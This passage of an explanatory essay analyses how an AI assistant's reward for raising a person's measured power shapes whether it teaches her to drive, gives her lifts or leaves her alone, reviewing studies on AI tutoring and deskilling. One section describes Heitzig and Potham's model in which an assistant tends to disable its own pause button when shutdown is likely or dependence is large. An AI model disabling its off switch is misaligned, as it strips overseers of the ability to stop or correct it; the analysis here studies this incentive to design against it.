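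It is better to count combinations of skills than to change the individual weights. Heitzig and Potham's formula allows this because a goal can be any set of states, including "speaks Finnish and plays the cello". If a modeller lists only the ten single skills and ignores delay, the learner's power is $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, in every row of the table. If the modeller also lists the pairs, the learner's power is still 3.32 bits with 500 hours but rises to $\log_2 55$, or 5.78 bits, with 1,000.

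Delay makes the separate weights misleading in another way, because each is calculated as if its skill were learned first. At ten hours a week, a 500-hour skill takes 50 weeks, so its credit is about 0.61 at a weekly discount factor of 0.99. Adding the separate credits for two such skills gives 1.21. But if she learns them one after the other, she finishes the second in week 100 and its credit is only 0.37, so the pair is worth 0.97.

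Learning one skill can also make another quicker to learn. By the Foreign Service Institute's averages, Spanish and Portuguese take 600 class hours each, so she couldn't learn both in 1,000 hours. She could if knowing Spanish cut the time for Portuguese by a third, which is plausible for two such similar languages. Counting the hours for each language separately would then understate her options.

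Sometimes a skill is not a real option for a person until they have another skill. Wolff and de-Shalit describe courses in Israel that help people stop drinking by having them discuss their habits in Hebrew. One immigrant from Russia was so determined to take such a course that he asked for eighteen months in prison, where he would be forced to attend. Once there, he found that his Hebrew was too poor to follow the discussions.

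## When an assistant gains by teaching

Suppose an assistant's reward is the rise in a person's power, measured in bits with Heitzig and Potham's formula. For having taught Mara to drive, it gets her power afterwards minus her power before the first lesson. She starts with four goals she can certainly attain and ends with five. If the measure already gives the trip to the city a credit of $C$ before she learns, the reward is

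$$\log_2 5-\log_2\left(4+C^2\right)=\log_2\frac{5}{4+C^2}$$

The formula doesn't apply to a fixed-skill model, where her power stays at 2 bits.

| How driving counts before she learns | Power before | Power after | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed-skill model, lessons have no effect | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0 |
| Not at all until she has learned | 2.000 | 2.322 | 0.322 |
| At a $C$ of 0.65 | 2.147 | 2.322 | 0.175 |
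| In full | 2.322 | 2.322 | 0 |

The assistant gains nothing by teaching Mara under either model. In the fixed-skill model she can't learn, and in the other, skills she could learn already count as hers. She gets no lesson in either case, but an engineer who wanted the assistant to teach would have to change each model differently. The first would need to let practice improve her skills, and the second would need to give less credit for skills she hasn't learned yet.

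An assistant gets the largest reward for teaching, 0.32 bits, when it knows lessons work but counts only what Mara can do now. If it already counts her driving at 0.65, the reward drops to 0.18 bits, which is what she gains from no longer having to wait or risk failing.

These rewards assume that Mara succeeds, but before the course starts, the assistant has to allow for the 20% chance that she fails. If failing leaves her with just her four old goals, the average reward for starting is 0.26 bits instead of 0.32, or 0.11 instead of 0.18. If she was about to book lessons anyway, the assistant adds less, because most of the rise would have happened without its help.

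Heitzig and Potham also give the assistant its own discount factor, which sets how much Mara's power in future weeks counts today. Lowering this factor and lowering the one for her goals have opposite effects on the incentive to teach. If the factor for her goals drops from 0.99 to 0.9 a week, driving hardly counts toward her power before she learns it, so the reward for teaching her rises to almost 0.32 bits. If the assistant's own factor drops to 0.9, a reward twenty weeks away keeps only 12% of its value. If a researcher set both to 0.9, the assistant would get a larger reward for teaching Mara but would heavily discount it if it took many weeks to arrive.

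### Rewards before she can drive

An assistant can gain by teaching before the person has learned the skill. Suppose the assistant sets up a driving simulator for Mara, which would cut the course to 10 weeks and raise her chance of passing to 90%. Her $C$ rises from 0.65 to $0.9\times0.99^{10}$, or about 0.81, and her power rises by 0.07 bits as soon as the simulator is set up, before she has used it.

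That leaves 0.10 bits for the teaching itself. Partial credit has the odd effect that the better the assistant is at teaching, the less it gains by doing it. If it could teach Mara to drive in one week without fail, her $C$ would already be 0.99 and the lessons would add only 0.006 bits, so the assistant would have almost no reason to do more than offer the course.

Mara may want only the offer of lessons, but she would lose it if the assistant broke down, while she would keep a skill she had already learned. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the assistant assume a small probability that it will start acting at random or even working against people's power. Under that assumption, an offer of lessons is worth less, and the reward for actually teaching her goes back up.

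### Helping and teaching at once

So far the assistant has treated teaching as separate from helping. In a car with shared control, where software and driver both steer, the assistant can help and teach at the same time.

In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Bragg and Brunskill (2020) proposed an early method of this kind, called Stochastic Q Bumpers. The software estimates how much worse the learner's move is than the expert's. If the difference is below a threshold, the learner's move goes through. If it is above the threshold, the software may substitute the expert's move, and it is more likely to do so when the mistake is worse. Learners therefore see what their small mistakes lead to without crashing every time. However, the method assumes that the learner improves the way a particular machine-learning algorithm does, which is true of simulated pilots but may not be true of people.

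Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, drop that assumption. They start from an idea of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that people learn most from tasks just beyond what they can do alone but within what they can do with help. They turn this into a number for each situation $s$:

$$\text{learnability}(s)=\mathbb{E}[\text{score from } s \text{ with help}]-\mathbb{E}[\text{score from } s \text{ alone}]$$

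Imagine that Mara's scores out of 100 looked like this:

| Situation | Alone | With help | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Empty straight road | 95 | 97 | 2 |
| Tight parking space | 40 | 85 | 45 |
| Spin on black ice | 5 | 8 | 3 |

The driver should gain from practising parking, but not from the straight road, where she has nothing to learn, or the spin, which she can't manage even with help. Srivastava and colleagues use recorded attempts to estimate scores with and without help, then rescale the gap to lie between 0 and 1.

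The software next steers the learner toward learnable situations. It compares several paths the car could take over a short distance ahead and scores each one partly on its average learnability and partly on how well it does the task. The two parts had equal weight in the experiments. The software makes the first move of the best path, then repeats the comparison. On a racetrack, for instance, it would nudge a slow driver to take a tight bend wide, but would have a faster driver concentrate on what comes after the middle of the bend.

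Finally, the software reduces its help in the situations it has steered the learner into. If $\alpha$ is its normal share of control, its share in situation $s$ is

$$\alpha'=\alpha\,(1-\text{learnability}(s))$$

With a normal share of 80% and a learnability of 0.5, the software keeps 40%. It backs off because people can connect a result with what they did only if they mostly caused it. If a driver turns too late and the car still takes the bend perfectly, the driver may conclude that turning late is fine.

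Srivastava and colleagues first tried this on simulated learners in a spacecraft-landing game. After 300 attempts, these learners landed better on their own than learners trained with any of three other kinds of help, including Bragg and Brunskill's. They also did better than learners who had practised without help, crashing often.

### Sixty people in a driving simulator

The researchers then ran two studies with 30 people each, mostly university students. Participants drove alone, practised, then drove alone again. A third practised with Proximal State Nudging, a third with ordinary shared control in which the software had a fixed 80% share, and a third by themselves.

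One study gave drivers two laps of practice on a simulated two-mile racetrack. The nudged drivers improved their unaided lap time about five times as much as drivers with ordinary shared control, but significantly less than people who practised alone. The nudged drivers gained more in smoothness and in how closely they followed an expert's line, and during practice they had fewer than half as many collisions as those practising alone.

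Srivastava and colleagues suggest that people practising alone focused on lap time and neglected other aspects of good driving. They may be right, but participants were told to drive the lap as fast as possible.

The other study was on parallel parking. People had four practice attempts, and the assistant nudged one group by guiding them to whichever of eight starting points had the highest learnability. Afterwards, the nudged group had improved more in parking time and collisions than people who had practised alone or with ordinary shared control, though the statistically strong effects were mainly for a starting angle that nobody had practised. At that angle, the nudged group's gain was more than seven times that of the group with ordinary shared control. During practice, the nudged group had fewer than 60% as many collisions as people practising alone, but the group with ordinary shared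 control had the fewest.

On this evidence, nudging teaches better than ordinary shared control and is safer than practising alone. Whether it teaches better than practising alone depends on the measure. Mara might do as well or better by herself in a simulator, where a crash does no harm. On a real road, nudging would probably be the better choice because she would have fewer collisions.

Everyone took the final test within about an hour of starting, so the studies can't show whether the skill lasted. The software also used fixed learnability figures from earlier groups of novices. Fixed figures are reasonable for an hour, but over twenty weeks the software would keep steering Mara toward what beginners need long after she stopped being one.

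### Rewarding the change in skill

Proximal State Nudging uses the gap between scores with and without help as a stand-in for learning. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) rewards learning more directly. The coach's objective is how well the learner would do from now on if the coach left. This is slow to compute, so in training the coach's reward is the learner's current skill level minus the level one step earlier. This is the same kind of before-and-after reward described earlier, but measured in units of skill instead of bits.

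The training reward is provably a sound substitute for the full objective under a mild condition, that more skill never makes unaided results worse on average. Under this condition, a coach that makes improvement at least as likely as another coach does at every skill level also does at least as well on unaided results. The training reward counts only skill already gained, while the full objective also gives some credit for skill not yet learned, because it lets the learner keep improving alone after the coach leaves.

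In the study, 33 people raced a simulated drone for about 40 minutes, eleven with each of three coaches. Unaided lap time fell by 27.9% with the new coach, by 11.3% with one that withdrew help on a fixed schedule, and by 6.2% with one that made the smallest corrections needed to avoid failure. The differences between the groups weren't statistically significant ($p$ between 0.09 and 0.16), which is unsurprising with eleven people in each. Nobody practised alone, so the study lacks the comparison that would be most useful after the racetrack result.

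The coach was also trained on simulated learners, who gain or lose skill with set probabilities after each success or failure. Beginners in this simulation learn more from success than from failure, while the reverse is true of skilled learners. If real people learn differently, the coach's way of teaching may not suit them.

### Whether chat assistants teach

Many more people use a chatbot than have a drone coach. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that support human agency, including encouraging learning. In each of the 500 learning tests, a user asks a question and requests guidance without the answer. In one, a statistics student wants to understand why a measure of fit keeps falling as they add variables, and asks the assistant to walk them through it without explaining directly.

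Every reply starts with ten points. It loses seven for giving the answer, five for giving a method the user can follow without thinking, and four for asking no guiding questions, with smaller deductions for things like confusing explanations. The average score was 33.5%, and the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 62.0%. A typical reply gave a detailed explanation and then stated the answer, although the user had asked it not to.

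AI models did the grading, and two of the graders, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed less about learning than about any of the other five behaviours. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the scores as a target.

The models in that test are now old, and each gave only one reply. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models in 48,540 six-turn conversations with simulated users. Models score higher for guiding a student toward their own solution and lower for doing the work without any instruction. Of the 14 areas tested, models did worst in learning and skill development. According to MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, they showed the desirable behaviours there in 45.9% of tests and avoided the harmful ones in only 16.3%. One model first asked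 for a student's own ideas, then supplied a thesis, an outline and a complete essay.

These are stress tests in which simulated users secretly try to draw out the bad behaviour, so a pass rate of 16.3% doesn't mean that models do students' work in five out of six ordinary conversations. The scores also don't measure whether anyone learned anything.

Part of the explanation is probably how developers train these models. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) notes that training for helpfulness favours answering a request directly, which conflicts with leading a student to the answer in stages. When an assistant's reward depends on how good the current reply looks, training in effect ignores what happens after that reply, and almost every skill takes longer than one reply to learn.

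A chatbot can help students learn when it is designed to guide them. In an undergraduate statistics course, *Beyond Access* (2026) compared students who had a guiding chatbot, an unrestricted one, or none. On the last of three quizzes taken without help, the guided group scored about 23 points higher than the group with no chatbot, with a 95% interval from 5 to 39. It also scored about 14 points higher on the final exam, but the interval for that difference included zero.

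### Twenty party tricks

An assistant that gains by teaching may teach the wrong things. Heitzig and Potham's formula treats all goals alike, so folding a napkin into a swan counts as much as driving to the city. Suppose Mara could certainly learn the swan in one week and driving in twenty. If skills count only once she has learned them, learning either one adds 0.32 bits, or 0.32 a week for the swan and 0.016 a week for driving. If she instead spent the twenty weeks learning a new skill like the swan each week, she would have 24 sure goals, worth 4.58 bits, but she still couldn't leave the village.

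Giving learnable skills partial credit in advance removes most of this bias. The swan already counts at 0.99, so the assistant gains only 0.006 bits by teaching it. If she is certain to pass, teaching her to drive gains 0.10 bits over twenty weeks, or 0.005 a week, so the two are now nearly level. This is a practical argument for partial credit that holds whether or not being able to learn something is a way of being able to do it.

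Scoring the two skills equally isn't good enough, since almost anyone would rather drive than fold napkins. The list of goals can help separate them. If it includes seeing a doctor, taking a job in the city and visiting her sister, driving adds three goals and folding a napkin swan still adds one. But somebody has to write the list, and one that counted swans, frogs and water lilies as separate goals would favour napkins again.

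The more direct remedy is to weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it. Heitzig and Potham mention this as a compromise between their approach and inferring what people want. It would make the swan nearly worthless, but it brings back some of the guessing they wanted to avoid. If the weights came from a village where women rarely drive, they could make Mara's driving nearly worthless too.

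Their formula has a different kind of built-in limit, because it accounts for people choosing badly when they have too many options. They calculate that, when each action leads to a different result, the best number of options is about six for a person who picks the better of two actions 88% of the time, and about 54 for a person who does so 98% of the time. An assistant using this formula would eventually stop adding tricks, though only after quite a few if Mara chooses well.

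### Time in lessons

Lessons also take time that Mara could spend on other things. Suppose they take the evenings when she would have visited her neighbour, so that for twenty weeks she has three sure goals instead of four. She loses 0.415 bits in each of those weeks and gains 0.32 in each week after she passes. If we add up the weeks without discounting, her gains exceed her losses after about 26 weeks of driving.

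Heitzig and Potham's own method of adding up power over time gives bad weeks extra weight. With the relevant parameters set to 1, she needs about 33 weeks. If the assistant keeps starting her on new skills before then, she may spend years learning without getting to use the freedom those skills would give her.

Their formula for groups can favor teaching Mara's cousin before Mara, despite the cousin's 40% chance of passing, because it gives more weight to people with little power. If the cousin can be sure of reaching only two goals and Mara four, teaching the cousin improves the group's score by about two-thirds more than teaching Mara would, with the parameters set to 1 and skills counted only once learned. If the two started with equal power, the formula would favor teaching Mara first.

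People often don't want a lesson. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) reports that 49.0% of students ignored a chatbot's guidance, 20.8% reworded their questions to get round it, and 18.3% asked outright for the answer. Apart from whether an assistant may press on without consent, lessons that people dodge are unlikely to teach them much. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) leaves the chatbot free to answer but gives learners feedback that helps them decide how much help to ask for. This approach reduced how much of the thinking they handed over.

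### Overestimating what someone can learn

Small errors in estimating Mara's chance of passing hardly matter. With partial credit, the average reward for starting her lessons is 0.11 bits if her chance is 80% and 0.10 bits if it is 100%. A large error matters more. If her chance were really 10%, the average reward would be 0.03 bits, and an assistant that assumed 80% would fill twenty weeks of her evenings with a course she would almost certainly fail.

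The gap between helped and unhelped scores can produce errors of this size. Mara's neighbour, who has poor eyesight, would park badly alone and well with software doing most of the steering. Srivastava and colleagues' measure would rate parking as highly learnable for him because the gap is large, but no amount of practice would close that gap. Better software makes the problem worse because it raises the helped score even when the person can't improve. An assistant should therefore check whether the unhelped score rises with practice, and lower its estimate of learnability if it doesn't.

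Scores from helped sessions can also mislead about how well people will do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve logic puzzles by putting six objects in order. In the middle phase, some of them could have an AI reveal where an object belonged, for a small penalty. The researchers then used performance in that phase to predict how people would do alone. Those who had asked for help placed 0.22 fewer objects correctly per minute than predicted, while those who had not asked placed 0.15 more.

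People chose whether to ask for help, so the result doesn't prove that the help caused the shortfall. The cause makes little difference to an assistant judging what Mara has learned. If it goes by how well she drives with its help, it will probably overestimate her progress. The simplest way to find out what she has learned is to let her drive for a few minutes without it.

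## When an assistant gains by doing the task itself

Suppose the assistant skips the lessons and offers to drive Mara to the city whenever she asks. Heitzig and Potham's $C$, the discounted probability that she reaches a goal, takes the assistant's behaviour into account. If she knows about the offer and the assistant keeps to it, her $C$ for the city rises from 0.65 to 0.99, and her power rises from 2.15 to 2.32 bits. She gains almost as much as she would from twenty weeks of successful lessons, and she gains it the same day. With the offer in place, lessons would add only 0.006 bits.

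The assistant doesn't have to drive Mara anywhere to earn this reward, as long as she can count on the offer. Heitzig and Potham prove, for a simple case with one fully rational person, that their assistant loses nothing and usually gains by committing in advance to what it would have done anyway, because people plan better when they know how it will act. The assistant can therefore raise Mara's power with very little effort by firmly promising her lifts.

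### Whether a lift on request is her own option

A woman with a chauffeur can get to the city, even though someone else drives. Most options depend on other people in some way. Mara, for example, can buy bread at the village shop only if the shopkeeper opens it. A measure of people's options that ignored other people's help would leave out much of what anyone can do. It would also give the assistant no credit for driving Mara's neighbour, whose eyesight rules out a licence, so the assistant would have no reason to give him lifts.

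A woman whose chauffeur quits can hire another one, but if nothing else in the village will drive Mara, she has the option only while the assistant keeps working and keeps agreeing to drive her. The assistant is then rewarded for an option that it can take away. If its model leaves out the chance that it will stop driving her, her measured power will stay high until it stops.

Dependence can also make an assistant harder to switch off. Heitzig and Potham analyse an assistant that controls whether its own pause button works. The person has power $y$ while the assistant is active and a smaller power $x$ while it is paused. The assistant tends to disable the button if the person is too likely to press it or if the gap between $y$ and $x$ is too large. In their example, with $y = 100$ and $x = 90$, the assistant leaves the button working only if the person's chance of pressing it at each opportunity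 is below about 1 in 11. By their approximation for large values, doubling the gap would roughly halve that limit.

Lifts widen the gap, because Mara loses them when she pauses the assistant. Lessons narrow it, because she can still drive.

Lifts should still count, but only for as long as they are likely to last, so the assistant's model has to include the possibility that the assistant itself will fail.

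### Planning for a breakdown

Heitzig and Potham propose adding a chance $\delta$ at each step that the assistant goes defunct and does nothing, either for a while or for good. They expect this to discourage the assistant from making people depend too much on its presence.

They set $\delta$, the assumed chance that the assistant fails in a given period, above $1-\gamma_r$, where $\gamma_r$ is the assistant's own discount factor. If that factor is 0.99 a week, the assistant must assume a failure chance of more than 1% a week, or more than 40% over a year. The average time to breakdown is then less than 100 weeks, which is about how far ahead the assistant looks. The assistant uses this assumed rate for planning, and a well-maintained assistant might fail much less often.

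A second addition covers an assistant that keeps running but turns against people. The model's state includes a "robot corrupted" flag, which has some chance of switching on permanently. Once the flag is on, the calculation reverses the sign of human power, so the assistant has to plan as if its later self will try to reduce that power. This favours benefits that a hostile assistant couldn't easily undo. Such an assistant could refuse to drive Mara or lock the car, but making her forget how to drive would be much harder.

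### Lifts or lessons

How likely does a breakdown have to be before lessons are the better choice? The following comparison is a simplified illustration, not Heitzig and Potham's formula. Lifts give Mara 1 unit a week until the assistant permanently fails. Lessons give her nothing for 20 weeks and then 0.8 units a week for good, to allow for her 80% chance of passing. With a weekly discount factor $\gamma$ and a weekly failure chance $\delta$, the totals are

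$$\text{lifts}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}\qquad\qquad \text{lessons}=\frac{0.8\,\gamma^{20}}{1-\gamma}$$

At a discount factor of 0.99, lessons are worth 65.4 units. Lifts from an assistant that never fails are worth 100, but their value falls to 65.4 when the chance of failure reaches about 0.5% a week. Above that rate, lessons are worth more. An assistant with this failure rate would last about three and a half years on average, which is not an especially pessimistic estimate for software.

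The break-even point depends heavily on the discount factor:

| Weekly discount factor | Value of lessons | Weekly failure chance above which lessons win |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.999 | 784 | 0.03% |
| 0.99 | 65.4 | 0.5% |
| 0.98 | 26.7 | 1.8% |
| 0.95 | 5.7 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | never |

In the last row, a single lift this week is worth more than a lifetime of driving that starts in twenty weeks, so lifts would still be the better choice even if the assistant were certain to break down next week. Heitzig and Potham's lower limit for $\delta$ is 1% at 0.99, which is enough to favour lessons. At 0.95 the limit is 5%, but lessons need 13%. A designer who wants the assistant to teach therefore has to check both numbers together.

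Temporary breakdowns matter much less. Suppose the assistant is out of order in some weeks but always comes back. At a discount factor of 0.99, giving lessons is better than doing the task only if the assistant is out of order more than about 35% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that Mara can finish her lessons if the assistant fails halfway through. If it is her only teacher and a failure ends the course, the break-even point rises from 0.5% to about 0.8% a week. If the chance of failure is 10% a week, lifts are again the better option, because the assistant would probably fail before she had learned to drive.

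An assistant that can give Mara both lifts and driving lessons should usually do both. It can drive her to the city while she is learning, and she can drive herself if it later fails. At the break-even point, lifts alone and lessons alone are each worth about 65 units, and the two together are worth about 92.

This changes if lifts make her less likely to learn. If the failure chance is 2% a week, adding lifts to the lessons is worthwhile unless it cuts her chance of passing from 80% to below about 50%. Nobody has tested this effect with lifts and lessons, but researchers have run similar experiments with programming, puzzles and arithmetic.

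### Whether help gets in the way of practice

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial of programmers learning Trio, an unfamiliar code library, with or without an AI assistant. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had programmed in Python every week for at least a year. They completed two coding tasks with Trio, then took a quiz on it. The group with AI scored 17% lower on the quiz and wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

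Mistakes may be part of the explanation. The Decoder reports that programmers without AI ran into more errors specific to Trio, which apparently helped them understand its main ideas. When an assistant prevents every error, the user loses the chance to find out what causes them.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered too. Those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or more on the quiz, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the participants chose how to use it, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn.

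Wu and colleagues' logic-puzzle experiment gives weaker evidence of harm. One group practised without AI, while two others could get AI hints, one for a small penalty and the other for a slightly larger one. All three took unaided tests before and after practice. The group without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, the larger-penalty group by 1.66, and the smaller-penalty group by 1.32. The difference between the group without AI and the smaller-penalty group was suggestive at best ($p<0.10$ on a one-sided test).

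The three groups were about equally accurate in the final test, but the people who had received the cheapest help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had received none. So help may have slowed their learning, but it didn't stop it.

Wu and colleagues also looked at how long people worked on a puzzle before asking for help. People who spent more of their practice time working alone improved more, but how often they asked for help didn't predict their improvement. Someone who asks three times after a long struggle may therefore learn more than someone who asks once at the start. This is a correlation, and the estimated effect was small, with an interval that almost reached zero.

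In the largest of these experiments, AI help did no detectable harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* had 704 people practise fraction arithmetic and then take a test without help. The AI offered guidance by default and gave complete answers only when someone explicitly asked. People with the AI got 77% of the practice problems right, compared with 68% for those without it. On the test, the AI group scored 62% and the other group 65%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the confidence interval was wide enough to include a substantial loss.

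Fewer than 40% of the people given this AI without any further intervention ever asked it for a complete answer. In an earlier experiment that also used fractions, and did find lower unaided scores, 61% of participants said they used the AI mainly to get answers. The inconvenience of having to ask may have kept people practising.

Some participants got feedback on how they used the AI, which roughly halved their odds of asking for a complete answer. It also raised their odds of answering correctly in the test by about 50%, although the 95% interval just included no effect. Those who got only this feedback scored 67%, about the same as people who had practised without AI. Another group earned fewer points when they asked for more help. They used the AI less, but their test scores didn't improve, so an assistant that only discourages people from asking for help may not teach them more.

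### Months and years of help

A one-hour experiment can't show what happens to someone who has help for years. The strongest medical evidence of harm concerns endoscopists, doctors who look for growths in the bowel that may become cancerous. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites a study that compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after AI assistance was introduced. The share in which doctors found such a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. These were experienced doctors, so the drop suggests that help can erode a skill people already have, though other changes over the same months could account for some of it.

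Other studies that Yao reviews are more encouraging. In high-school mathematics, a standard version of ChatGPT raised students' grades during practice by 48% but lowered their grades in exams without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades but did not lower exam grades. In a call centre, workers who had been using an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it, presumably because they had learned something from its suggestions.

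In a three-month experiment, AI improved the drafts that patent lawyers wrote with its help. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it outperformed the control group, while junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average. But the juniors' scores were more often either good or poor, which suggests that AI taught some of them and did the work for others. An average can hide both effects, so Mara's assistant would need to know which one applied to her.

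Yao's own study covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among users not linked to two elite contests that ban AI, those who showed these signs more strongly gained less in skill rating. A difference of one standard deviation in these signs went with a gain about 18 points smaller, or 6% of the average gain.

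Among users who had qualified for those contests, the link was smaller and not statistically significant. Yao suggests that people who get through qualifying rounds without AI tend to use it to support their practice. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Someone who practises on easy problems would also solve more of them at the first attempt, and might improve slowly without using AI at all.

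Together, these studies suggest that help does the most damage when it replaces the work a person would have learned from. A lift in Mara's first week replaces very little, because she couldn't have driven to the city anyway. In week eighteen, the same lift may replace an hour of practice with her instructor. An assistant that wants to help her and also let her learn could drive her freely at first, and later ask whether she would like to drive.

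### How much practice a backup needs

Firms that use AI have a similar problem. *Managing the Human Fallback* models a worker who is less productive than the AI but has to take over when it fails. The worker's skill depends on how involved the firm keeps them, but because the AI is more productive, involving the worker lowers the firm's output while the AI is working. The firm chooses how much to involve the worker in each of two periods.

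Let $\pi$ be the chance that the AI fails, $e$ the rate at which unused skill erodes, and $\ell$ the rate at which an involved worker learns. The level of involvement that keeps the worker's skill steady is

$$h=\frac{e}{e+\ell\pi}$$

where 0 means leaving everything to the AI and 1 means involving the worker fully. The paper's numerical example uses $e=0.3$ and $\ell=0.5$. With those values, the worker needs an involvement of 0.57 if the AI fails 45% of the time, 0.86 if it fails 10% of the time and 0.98 if it fails 1% of the time. A more reliable AI gives the worker fewer chances to practise taking over, so the firm has to involve the worker more to prevent the skill from fading. But it also has less reason to bother, because it will rarely need that skill.

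The firm gains from having a worker practice when the extra work the person could do during future AI failures is worth more than the output lost now plus the higher wage a more skilled worker will command. In the basic model, how well the AI performs in the second period when it works does not affect this decision, because the firm will then need the worker's skill only if the AI fails. The firm therefore has a target level of skill, which rises with the chance of future failure. It involves the least skilled workers most, because they have the most to learn and cost less to employ. It lets skills decline among workers who are well above the target.

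The pattern can reverse if workers can change jobs. Workers prefer employers who help them build valuable skills, and skill gains are worth the most to those who are already skilled. Firms competing for these skilled workers may give them the most practice and neglect beginners.

An assistant that adopted the basic rule would teach Mara just enough to manage when it breaks down. It might make sure she could drive to a doctor in an emergency, then let her skill fade. That suits a firm that cares about output, but Mara might want to drive for other reasons, and any skill she has would stay with her if she replaced the assistant.

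The main version of the model also assumes that nobody learns from an AI that never fails, however involved they are. This is strange for driving, where a learner can practise every week beside an instructor who never makes a mistake. The paper checks some of its results under other assumptions, including one that lets people learn without failures. In practice, people can get experience without waiting for the AI to fail. The paper mentions workplaces that require people to handle a minimum number of cases before they get access to AI, or to commit to a judgement before they consult it. Mara's assistant could similarly leave every other Saturday's trip to her once she was safe to drive.

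### Writing the predictable parts

An assistant can also do just part of a task. Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant does only the predictable parts and leaves the open choices to the programmer. This looks like a good compromise between helping people and leaving them in control.

To train it, the researchers took 4,138 programming problems, each with an attempted solution by another language model that stood in for the programmer. They cut each solution at a random point and had a language model estimate how likely the next piece of text was, then the next two pieces, and so on. They kept the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold and trained the assistant to write it:

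$$i^*=\max\left\{\,i:\; -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\text{next } i \text{ pieces}\mid \text{text so far})<\eta\,\right\}$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the language model's estimate and $\eta$ sets the threshold. In the simulated tests $\eta$ was 0.32, which corresponds to a minimum combined probability of about 0.8. If the next three pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.9, their combined probability is 0.81, so the assistant learns to write all three. If the fourth has a probability of 0.5, the combined probability drops to 0.41, so the assistant learns to stop before it. The study with real programmers used an $\eta$ of 4, which lowers the minimum to about 0.06 and allows much longer suggestions.

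A predictable action contributes little to empowerment because it carries little information. The mutual information between a programmer's next piece of text and the later program can't exceed the entropy of that text. If anyone could guess what the programmer will type next, typing it gives the programmer almost no influence over how the program turns out. The assistant writes that text instead, so the programmer sooner reaches a point where their choice matters.

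Having an assistant write the predictable part of a program works well for someone who could have written it themselves. When the assistant completes a standard loop, an experienced programmer is spared some typing, but a beginner may miss the exercise that would have taught them how loops work. The loop is equally predictable to the language model in both cases, because the model estimates what programmers usually write, not what this programmer knows.

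*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, uses two terms for this difference. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse, as may have happened to the endoscopists. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill that should have formed. The coding assistant could cause some deskilling in an expert, but the greater danger for a beginner is never-skilling. A beginner might finish many programs and make real decisions about each one without learning to write a simple one alone.

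Ellis and colleagues didn't test for this. Their participants spent 25 minutes on a problem without help, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants. A final unaided problem would have helped show whether anyone had learned or forgotten anything. The simulated programmers in their other tests were language models that didn't learn from practice.

If the assistant instead estimated what each particular person is likely to type, it would stop early for a beginner, whose next line is hard to predict, and leave more of the program to them. But the line may be unpredictable because the beginner is guessing. Entropy alone can't distinguish a programmer choosing between two good designs from one who has no idea where the brackets go, so the assistant would leave both alone, although the second may need a hint.

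A better test is whether the person has already written that kind of code correctly without help. If so, the assistant can complete the code. If not, it can ask whether they want to learn how, and write it for them if they don't. Many people only want a working program and may reasonably decide they will never need to write a loop themselves.

The same approach would seem odd if applied to driving. The predictable parts of a drive are working the clutch, changing gear and staying in lane, while the open choices are where to go and when to stop. An assistant that handled the predictable parts and left Mara the choices would be doing the job of a taxi driver. She would make every important choice on the way to the city, but after a hundred trips she still couldn't drive there herself.

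## When an assistant should leave people as they are

An assistant might leave Mara alone because its measure shows that neither lessons nor lifts would add to her options, or because she has a claim to run her own life without interference. If she asks for lessons, an assistant that had been respecting her wishes would book the first lesson, but an assistant relying on the measure would still have no reason to, because her request doesn't change what she can do according to the measure.

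### Recorded as a driver

Counting learnable skills in full can make the measure miss large gains. If Mara can't drive yet but already counts as able to drive to the city, neither driving lessons nor an offer of lifts will raise her measured power. The assistant therefore offers neither, and she stays in the village.

The mistake is harmless for something like an unfamiliar door latch, which she could work out in a minute. It becomes more serious the longer a skill would take to learn and the less certain it is that she would learn it.

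Giving people full credit for skills they could learn can also justify taking things away from them. Heitzig and Potham designed their formula for groups to protect people who have little choice. With its inequality parameter set to 1, if two people each have 1 bit of power, no gain to one can offset the other's loss of that bit. Suppose an assistant advises the council in the next valley, where a widower who can't drive can either stay at home or take the bus to town, which gives him 1 bit. Without the bus he would drop to 0, so the formula counts heavily against cancelling it. But if he counts as a driver because he could learn, he keeps his 1 bit because he can still get to town. Cancelling the bus then seems to do him no harm, and the smallest benefit to anyone else would justify it.

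Children would also get low priority. A healthy ten-year-old could learn almost anything in time, so if skills she could learn count in full over a long horizon, she might rank as the most powerful person in the village. A formula that gives priority to people with little power would then put her last.

### When staying at home looks like a preference

An assistant that infers what people want from their choices can also be wrong about which options they noticed. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she didn't notice the cheap one. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

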